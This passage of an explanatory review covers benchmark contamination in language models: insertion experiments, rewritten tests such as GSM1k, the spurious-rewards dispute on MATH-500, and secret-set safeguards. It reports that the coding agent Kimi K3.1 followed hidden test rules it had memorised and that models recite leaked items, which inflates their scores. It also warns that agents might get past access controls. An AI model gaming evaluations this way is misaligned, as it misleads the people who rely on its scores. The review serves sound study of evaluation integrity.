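A model's advantage on questions inserted into its training data disappears only if the text it trains on afterward is new. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the advantage shrank at first and then stayed above zero.

They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting every question from four benchmarks four times partway through its training. Accuracy immediately rose by an average of 17 points. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. The difference was no longer significant on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, but it wasn't necessarily zero, since the average gain across all four benchmarks was still 2.2 points.

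Exposure can raise translation scores even more. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted test sentences and their reference translations into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Scores on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the reference, rose by up to 60 points immediately after the insertion. By the end of training, the largest gain was about 30 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 9 for the smaller one. Little of the gain came from better translation, because gains were up to 26 points smaller on the next year's test, which the researchers had not inserted. Inserting only the source sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects.

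Copies seen early in training have the weakest lasting effect in all these experiments. In the Hubble suite, a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. Wei and colleagues found the most memorisation when all the copies came in the last quarter, but Bordt and colleagues found the largest effect when the copies were spread evenly, as did Kocyigit and colleagues. Copies leaked through web pages are more likely to be spread evenly, because developers usually shuffle their pretraining data.

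### The contamination paradox

These results seem to conflict. One copy of a test set can leave a measurable trace, yet 144 copies can fade to almost nothing. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this *The Contamination Paradox* and explain it by capacity and incentive. Capacity is the number of parameters available to store the test set. Incentive is how much memorising it would reduce the model's training loss, relative to everything else the model could learn. The incentive depends on the dose, the test set's share of the training data:

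dose = copies × tokens in the test set / total training tokens

For the 344-million-parameter model in the MATH experiment, one copy was a dose of 0.02%. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, one copy of MATH would be a dose of about 0.00001%, and matching the small model's dose would take about 2,200 copies. The lower dose would reduce one copy's effect on the score, but the largest Llama 3 model also has more than a thousand times as many parameters, which would increase it.

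This accounts well for the effects of model size, copies and other text. But it leaves out timing, even though two runs with the same dose and model size can end with very different scores depending on when the copies appeared in training.

### What post-training does to an earlier leak

Post-training can restore a score advantage from leaked test items that seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) extended the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters by 25 billion tokens, and put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion. By the end of the extension, the exposed models scored about the same as clean ones. They then gave both the same post-training, which contained no test items. In nearly every case the exposed model moved ahead again, by 2 to 4 points.

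Each of these gaps is weak evidence by itself. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference between two models has a margin of error of up to 3.8 points, and the researchers trained each model only once. The consistency across models and subjects is more persuasive. If the pattern holds up, a developer who checks for an effect right after pretraining could miss one that appears in the finished model.

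The type of post-training also mattered. Fine-tuning on worked examples widened the gap only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning widened it on related tests too, which suggests that the models had turned some of the leaked material into a more general skill. Several other reinforcement learning studies had reported that even random or incorrect rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on popular mathematics benchmarks, but the same methods seldom worked on Llama models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included those benchmarks, so the gains may not reflect better reasoning.

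Leaks during post-training can raise scores much more. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed 74 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned by other researchers on known material. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the gap between each model's scores on the original questions and on reworded ones. One pass through the test set added 6.2 points to this gap, the standard treatment added 18.7, and a higher learning rate added 22.6. Training on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions added nothing. Reworded copies can also help a model, as the experiments with semantic duplicates showed, so this measure may understate the full gain.

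### How far the results carry to frontier models

No one has published an experiment of this kind on a frontier model, which would require training it twice. Bordt and colleagues instead estimate forgetting from the settings of large training runs. At each step, the usual training method shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly. After T steps, at most about

e^(−λγT)

of an earlier update remains, where λ is the strength of the shrinkage and γ is the average learning rate. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, for example, 5% is left after 300,000 steps. In their small models, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. By this estimate, the largest Llama 3 model had forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end.

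That is not very reassuring, because if copies of a benchmark are spread evenly through the training data, 90% of them come later. The largest Llama 3 model also trained on only about twice the Chinchilla amount of text, while the small models needed five times the Chinchilla amount after the leak to forget it. Smaller commercial models often train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, which is closer to the conditions in which forgetting was strong.

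Small models are also a poor guide to how leaked tasks affect a capable model's score. The MATH models gained nothing on reworded problems, but larger models can benefit from rewordings and translations. But a capable model has less room to improve. If it would solve 95% of a benchmark unaided, exposure can add at most 5 percentage points. Exposure can therefore distort scores most on hard benchmarks, where a model would otherwise fail most of the items.

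The biggest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Frontier developers now use it on a large scale, often on tasks that resemble benchmarks, but the experiments above used short runs and small models. Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier training on test items. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports on a 3-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on test items and then given 280 steps of reinforcement learning. During those steps, its scores rose while a contamination detector's AUC fell from 0.91 to roughly chance.

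Exposure appears to affect current systems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which, in 23% of its attempts, a coding agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, while its predecessor never did. The agent kept following these requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. This is good evidence that the agent relied on something it had learned in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

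### Equal overlap, different effects

Inflation, f × (p(seen) − p(unseen)), depends on how much exposure improves performance as well as on f, the share of exposed items. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted complete translation tests into training data, so f was 100%. The tests covered well-resourced languages such as German and Russian, and also Yoruba, which they had left out of the rest of the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model gained up to 30 BLEU points on the well-resourced languages. On Yoruba to English, it scored 1.3 after 100 copies of the test and 1.4 without any, presumably because it had learned too little Yoruba to benefit from them.

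Exposure can even lower a score. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on the same items in a fill-in-the-blank format. The model did worse the more copies it had been trained on.

A correction based on overlap alone can therefore be badly wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as a failure. The model that scored 63.5% instead of 50% because 30% of the items had leaked would get an Anti-Hack score of 35%. That is a valid lower limit, but it is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected score is. If the whole benchmark had leaked, the Anti-Hack score would be zero, whether exposure had added 30 points or none.

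## Comparing scores on fresh or rewritten versions

Anyone can change a test, whereas only the developer can retrain a released model without the test items. A model's score should fall on new items of equal difficulty if it succeeded by remembering the original ones, and stay about the same if it has learned to do the task. The comparison requires no access to the training data, and it estimates how many percentage points exposure added to the score. New contest papers provide such a test every year, but for most benchmarks someone has to write one.

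### Three ways to change an item

A tester can change the bakery problem from earlier in three ways:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day? | 42 |
| Newly written | Cinema tickets cost 6 dollars. How much change does a family get from 50 dollars after buying five? | 20 |
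| New numbers and names | A florist sells 17 roses in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many roses does he sell that day? | 51 |
| New reasoning | A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning, twice as many as in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day? | 21 |

If a model does worse on newly written questions of equal difficulty, it had some advantage on the old ones. It may have trained on the old questions themselves, on reworded copies, or on practice material that the developer made to resemble the benchmark. The comparison does not show which of these happened.

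Changing only the numbers and names is a narrower test. A model that has memorised only the answer 42 will fail the florist question, so a large drop in score is strong evidence of memorised answers, provided the new arithmetic is no harder. A steady score is weaker evidence of generalisation, because a model that has memorised the worked solution can put the new numbers into it.

The last version reverses the relation between morning and afternoon. A drop on such questions means that the model's skill is narrower than its score suggested, but the model may not have seen the original, since people misread questions like this too. The wrong answers help explain the drop. A model that answers 42 is treating the question as the familiar one, while a model that answers 20 probably made an arithmetic mistake.

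### GSM1k

The best-known newly written test is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems that the company Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team matched the difficulty. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Reviewers, including a second person who solved each problem independently, cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. Models do worse with large numbers, so the team discarded another 170 to make the range of answer sizes about the same as in GSM8K.

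The team then checked whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, but with so few people, this check could easily miss a 10% difference in difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which trained only on text from before GSM8K existed, each scored about the same on both tests, but they solve so few of these problems that there is little room for a gap.

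In mid-2024, some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

Memorisation seems to explain part of the pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in ranks unexplained. Reworded copies and practice problems could explain some of the rest, because they can raise a score without making the exact test questions much more probable.

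A model whose score dropped could still solve problems it hadn't memorized. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why the best models showed no drop on GSM1k. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been capable enough to solve new problems despite having seen the old ones. The team prefers the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Either way, the GSM1k results are good evidence that the best models' scores were reliable, but not that their training data were clean.

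### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 original items and 75% on 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 11.6 points either way. The true change could be anything from a 17-point drop to a 7-point rise. Even if the model were equally good at both versions, it would score at least 5 points lower on the new one about one time in five. A 5-point drop would exceed the margin of error only with about 530 items in each version. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size, the tester would need about 1,100.

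Rewriting the same items makes the comparison more precise, because only the items whose result changes matter. If five of 100 items go from right to wrong and none goes from wrong to right, the chance that all five would get worse by luck is 1 in 32, or 3%. If eight get worse and three get better, the score also falls by 5 points, but the chance that eight or more of the 11 changes would be for the worse by luck is 11%.

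For a model that scores around 80%, the margin of error on the gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores is about 3 points. A drop of 8 points is well outside that margin, but a drop of 2 points in a single model could easily be due to chance. When a team tests many models, a few will exceed the margin by chance, so a drop in nearly every member of a model family is more convincing than a drop in one model.

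### Modified coding tasks in 2026

Developers sometimes rewrite benchmarks for their own reports, as Anthropic did with the chart-reading benchmark CharXiv. MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) is an independent rewrite of 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. It changes each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 83.8% to 68.0%. If the two versions had been unrelated sets of 89 tasks, with one attempt at each task, the margins of error on these drops would be about 13 and 12 points. The actual margins should be smaller, because the two versions share their underlying tasks and each model had several attempts. Luck is therefore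 unlikely to explain both drops.

Greater difficulty is a more plausible explanation, since every added requirement is another way to fail. DeepSeek's success rate on the modified tasks was 82% of its original rate, and Kimi's was 81%. We would expect such similar losses if the modified tasks were harder for every model, but also if the two developers had tuned their models to DeepSWE to the same degree. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that the models may be overfitted to the benchmark. Testing a model that was certainly not trained on DeepSWE would help distinguish between these explanations.

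A change that contradicts a remembered detail is easier to interpret. Kimi K3.1, the coding agent described in the previous section, kept following hidden test rules after auditors had changed a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Extra difficulty would not make a model follow a rule it had never seen.

In a repeat of that audit, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. For each of the four voices, it gave exactly the range used in the hidden tests, although the task specified none. Harmony textbooks print standard vocal ranges, so this example is less persuasive than the comparison with an earlier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so in one.

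### Unequal difficulty and familiar templates

The best check on difficulty is to give both versions to a model that cannot have seen the original. The tester can then subtract that model's drop:

excess drop = suspected model's drop − unexposed model's drop

If the suspected model falls from 80% to 68% and the unexposed model falls from 70% to 63%, the suspected model's drop is 5 points larger. The two models should have similar ability, because a harder test may lower a mediocre model's score more than an excellent one's. Subtracting one drop from the other also combines their sampling errors, so the margin of error grows by a factor of about 1.4.

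New items may also be less new than they appear. Developers often create practice problems by varying existing ones, so a model may have trained on GSM8K questions with different numbers. The tester would then find no drop in score between the original questions and the changed versions. In the same way, practice on half of the MuSR murder mysteries raised the score on the other half by as much.

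Some researchers write each problem as a small program that generates new numbers for every test, so no instance is used twice. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such programs cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. GSM1k covers more, but its annotators imitated GSM8K, so a model trained heavily on that style would be well prepared for both. A steady score on a parallel test supports the claim that a model can solve new problems of that type. A claim about reasoning in general requires new items that also differ in type, and matching their difficulty to the original test is much harder.

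### Random rewards and MATH-500

In 2025, a dispute about how reinforcement learning works came to depend on whether a model had already seen the test. When reinforcement learning is used for mathematics, the model usually answers each question several times and a program rewards the correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with increasingly worthless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500, which is 500 problems from the MATH test set. The model scored 49.4% before training.

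| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues took the results as support for the idea that reinforcement learning, at least at the scale of openly published work, brings out abilities learned in pretraining rather than teaching new ones.

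The proposed ability was code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted the output, because it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, over 90% of its answers contained code. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without additional training.

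They suggested that random rewards could push a model in one direction because of clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. The same limit would let a token at 0.85 rise to 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restrains its rise. Clipping would then favour whatever the model already tends to do.

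*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the model already tended to recall the answers to MATH-500. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
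| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the question with 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, as in the original, and correctly answered 7. Together with the comparisons to Llama and the newer benchmarks, this is very strong evidence that Qwen had trained on much of MATH-500.

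The problem extends beyond Qwen2.5. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter probe that counted only complete items that were not in the prompt. After answering a question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test items, reproducing 96% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* used newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have seen, to show that exposure also explained the gains from random rewards. A program generated expressions with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step problems. Exact answers were rare, so the correct reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right value. Training with this reward steadily improved the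 model, until it did better than the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gains largely disappeared on the ten-step ones. Rewarding the worst answers made performance collapse.

The paper concludes that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the explanation, but the arithmetic test was not a parallel version of MATH-500. Long calculations and competition problems require different skills, so the tests differed in more than whether the model had seen the problems. The paper also reports that a typical token in Qwen's ten-step answers had a probability of about 0.5. The model had no strong habit in those answers for clipping to amplify, so random rewards should have failed under the first team's explanation too.

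Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training cut-offs, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the contamination account, though 10.2 points on an AIME is only about three questions. They also found that the model could still solve common benchmark problems with the numbers changed, which memorised answers alone would not explain. When they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code.

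### A starting score that was too low

Part of the 21.4-point gain probably came from learning to handle the prompt format, not from recall or better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when its questions came in the official chat format, which the base model had not learned to use. Most of the apparent improvement only raised the model to the score it got without that format before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training.

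The sentence about Python raised the score by 15.0 points, which leaves 6.4 of the 21.4 points to be explained by random rewards. With 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is nearly 6 points if one treats them as separate samples.

### Later replies

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. Llama became worse at both. The team then copied internal signals from the trained Qwen into the original, layer by layer, and traced the new correct answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers, they could raise or lower scores on benchmarks they considered contaminated.

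This shows where the change happened, but it is weaker evidence that recall caused it. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. A question would also meet that test if the model had only learned to answer it in the right format. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two main contaminated benchmarks because its score changed so much, yet Qwen could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each. Either the model knew those answers in a form it could not recite, or something other than recall produced the gain.

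Other findings also cast doubt on the clipping explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training, and that the model often improved more without it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blame the training algorithm more broadly. They found that with random rewards, two other algorithms left performance roughly unchanged, while the kind used in the original study could raise or lower it considerably.

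Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If n of a group of G answers are correct, the random rewards deprive the correct answers of an average of

n × (G − n) / G

units of the credit that accurate rewards would give them. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only two are correct, and a smaller loss does not by itself explain a gain. Their evidence against contamination is a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, which rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 under random rewards before its training became unstable. By their own account, both the original Llama and the model that taught it show contamination on MATH-500, so the result does not exclude recall. *Mirage or Method?* also emphasises how well the model can already do the task before training.

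Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, that leaked items are not the whole explanation. They trained OLMo 2 with random rewards and tested it on synthetic arithmetic problems. They compared a version from the end of the main pretraining stage with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding curated, task-focused data. They trained each version 16 times, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both. When the later version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points from a starting score of 13.5%, while the earlier version gained 2.9 points from 2.5%.

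The best runs exaggerate the typical gain. One run using answers written by the earlier version raised the later version's score to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. A model that improves without seeing a real problem is probably learning to use a method or format it already knows.

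These gains could come from practice on the same type of problem, but not from recalling the test problems, which were synthetic. OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K's practice questions, and the improvement from random rewards became large only after task-focused data was added to its training. The results therefore count against leaked answers as the full explanation, but not against familiar templates.

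*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause of the gains unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. There is more agreement about whether the gains show improved ability. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their summary to say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A newly written counterpart to MATH-500, matched as carefully as GSM1k was to GSM8K, would help show how much of the gain was recall. If random rewards raised the score equally on both versions, memorised answers could not be the main cause.

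## Keeping test items secret

A newly written test loses much of its value once its items enter a training corpus, so some benchmark owners never publish their items. Readers have to trust these owners, because outsiders cannot check secret questions for errors, which are common even in public tests such as SWE-Bench Pro. The owners also have to show the items to any model they test.

### What each safeguard depends on

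Withholding the items works only if everyone with a copy keeps it private, including the people who wrote and reviewed the questions. A less strict measure is to put the file online but require users to request access. The hosting site Hugging Face does this for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) still reports finding open copies on the site. Anyone with access can upload the questions again.

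Encryption makes a file unreadable without a key, so a web crawler collects nothing useful. But testers need the key, and one decrypted copy on a public site undoes the protection. Han and colleagues at Scale AI also warn that more capable agents may get past access requests and simple encryption on their own. Encryption is safer over a short period, such as the week that the First Proof mathematicians kept their answers encrypted.

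A canary string keeps a benchmark out of training data only if developers choose to filter for it and every copy of the benchmark still carries it. Han and colleagues found that third parties had removed the strings from copies of HLE and GPQA. A string drawn at random from a secret list can prove exposure afterwards, but it prevents exposure no better than an ordinary canary string.

In third-party evaluation, an outside organisation holds the items, runs the model and publishes the score, so the developer never receives a file to train on. But a closed model runs on its developer's servers, so each test sends the questions to the company with the most to gain from them. The evaluator can ask for a contract that requires the developer to delete the prompts or not train on them, but it usually can't check whether the developer complies. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of test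 runs. If each run had an independent 1% chance of leaking the items (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in 50 runs would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

Insisting on such a contract can leave a model untested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of puzzle benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required that data from the model's use be retained.

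### Secret items that are not new

A secret item may still not be new to the model. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination, and a held-out set prevents only one of them, exposure of the item itself. The model could, for example, have trained on the material the item was written from.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, provided an example of this in July 2026. Its own benchmark, CursorBench, is meant to imitate the terse instructions that programmers give to coding agents, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. A note in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, and that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear and left the score out of the announcement,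 although a chart caption on its product page, *Grok 4.5*, lists CursorBench among the results.

Cursor did not report that the benchmark's tasks had leaked, but the snapshot could have helped Grok 4.5 even if they hadn't. If the snapshot was more recent than the change that a task asks for, it could contain the solution. If it was older, the model would still have been familiar with the code. Cursor published neither the snapshot's date nor a score for a version of the model trained without it. It has removed the data for future models and revised the benchmark. Cursor reports that the later Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1, but a different model's score on a new version of the benchmark cannot show how much the snapshot helped Grok 4.5.

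Hiding the tasks from outsiders could not have prevented this leak, because Cursor owned the benchmark and also supplied trillions of tokens of its own data for training. Checking the training data against the benchmark's source code might have prevented it.

### Access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI reported a record score for its o3 model. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions of all but a held-out set. The contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before it announced o3.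 Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told critics OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders cannot confirm that it kept it. A promise not to train also doesn't rule out other uses of the problems. For example, a company could test many versions of a model on them and release the one that did best, which would raise the score.

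The held-out set was meant to settle such doubts. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had not seen it. The later clarification describes a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

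Romer is right that this would be a better test. Withholding the solutions still gives considerable protection, because the problems are hard to solve. But a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. It could also train a model without solutions by rewarding the model's most common answer, as Shao and colleagues did with Qwen. The set is also small. A model that scores 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so only a large advantage on the other problems would be detectable.

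### ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so a model should not be able to prepare for any particular one.

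*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the foundation divides the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. It publishes 400 training tasks so that anyone can learn the format and the basic concepts. Another 120 tasks are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test commercial models. The last 120 are private, which means only a few trusted parties can see them. The foundation uses these to decide the results of an annual competition.

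In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires model providers to retain no data but acknowledges that some of its "semi-private" tasks may leak over time, because it sends them to other companies' servers. It also keeps web search off during tests, since a model's search queries could reveal a task. For further protection, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between a model's scores on public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap becomes less informative as models improve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so its public score could be at most 2.5 points higher. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts an outside submission only if the two scores are within 3 points. On 120 tasks, four extra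 failures would exceed that limit, so chance could easily disqualify an honest entry.

### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 on 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1. It solved 75.7% of them, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) presents this as evidence that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. It also reports that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, and that ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

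ARC Prize publishes ARC-AGI's training tasks for models to train on, and nobody has shown that o3 was trained on the semi-private tasks. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* therefore goes too far in accusing OpenAI of training on the test. But o3 had been trained on about 300 puzzles in the same format, so its score is good evidence that it could solve new ARC puzzles and weaker evidence that it could adapt to an unfamiliar kind of task. In *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that nobody could tell how important the advance was without outside scientific scrutiny.

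The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the same set, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. The drop doesn't reliably measure how much the practice had helped, because the released o3 was a different model that had less computation available, could process images, and had been tuned for chat. Another forum comment, *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of the preview's training data. As with the GPQA questions in Soofi S, the small fraction is not much reassurance. To find out how much the practice helped, OpenAI would have to train the preview model again without the puzzles.

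Claude Opus 4.5, like o3, trained on ARC tasks. Its system card first stated that it had trained only on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the card to say that it had mixed the public training and test tasks and trained the model on part of the mixture. It also replaced the public test scores with semi-private ones. The public scores could no longer show how the model would do on new tasks, and without a semi-private set Anthropic would have had no scores to replace them with.

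Chollet and colleagues found signs of similar exposure in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours, but Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning. Green is the colour ARC assigns to 3. This is strong evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, though not that it had seen any secret task. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a model can overfit even a private set if its tasks are too similar to the public ones, but they could not measure how much this had raised scores.

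ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the grids with interactive games. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on it that July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the secret ones. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. This is consistent with the gain being partly specific to ARC, although the two tests may also require different skills.

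### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If leaks were the main reason that benchmarks wear out, private ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference among 60 benchmarks and found none. They call a benchmark saturated when its results no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest score anyone has reached. Their index is

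S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 if the five best models have equal scores and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

The standard error in this formula is unusual because it treats a test of n items as if it had only √n. Suppose a test has 400 items and the two scores are 92% and 88%. The index is then 0.84, which counts as highly saturated. With the ordinary standard error for 400 items, it would be 0.03. Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. The choice hardly changes how the benchmarks rank by saturation, but only 18.3% of them fall in the same one of the study's five categories under both standard errors.

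A bigger problem is that only four of the 60 benchmarks in the comparison were private. If private benchmarks saturate half the time, roughly the rate in the whole sample, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would be saturated. Even that result would therefore have been weak evidence that secrecy helps, and the lack of a visible difference is weak evidence that it doesn't.

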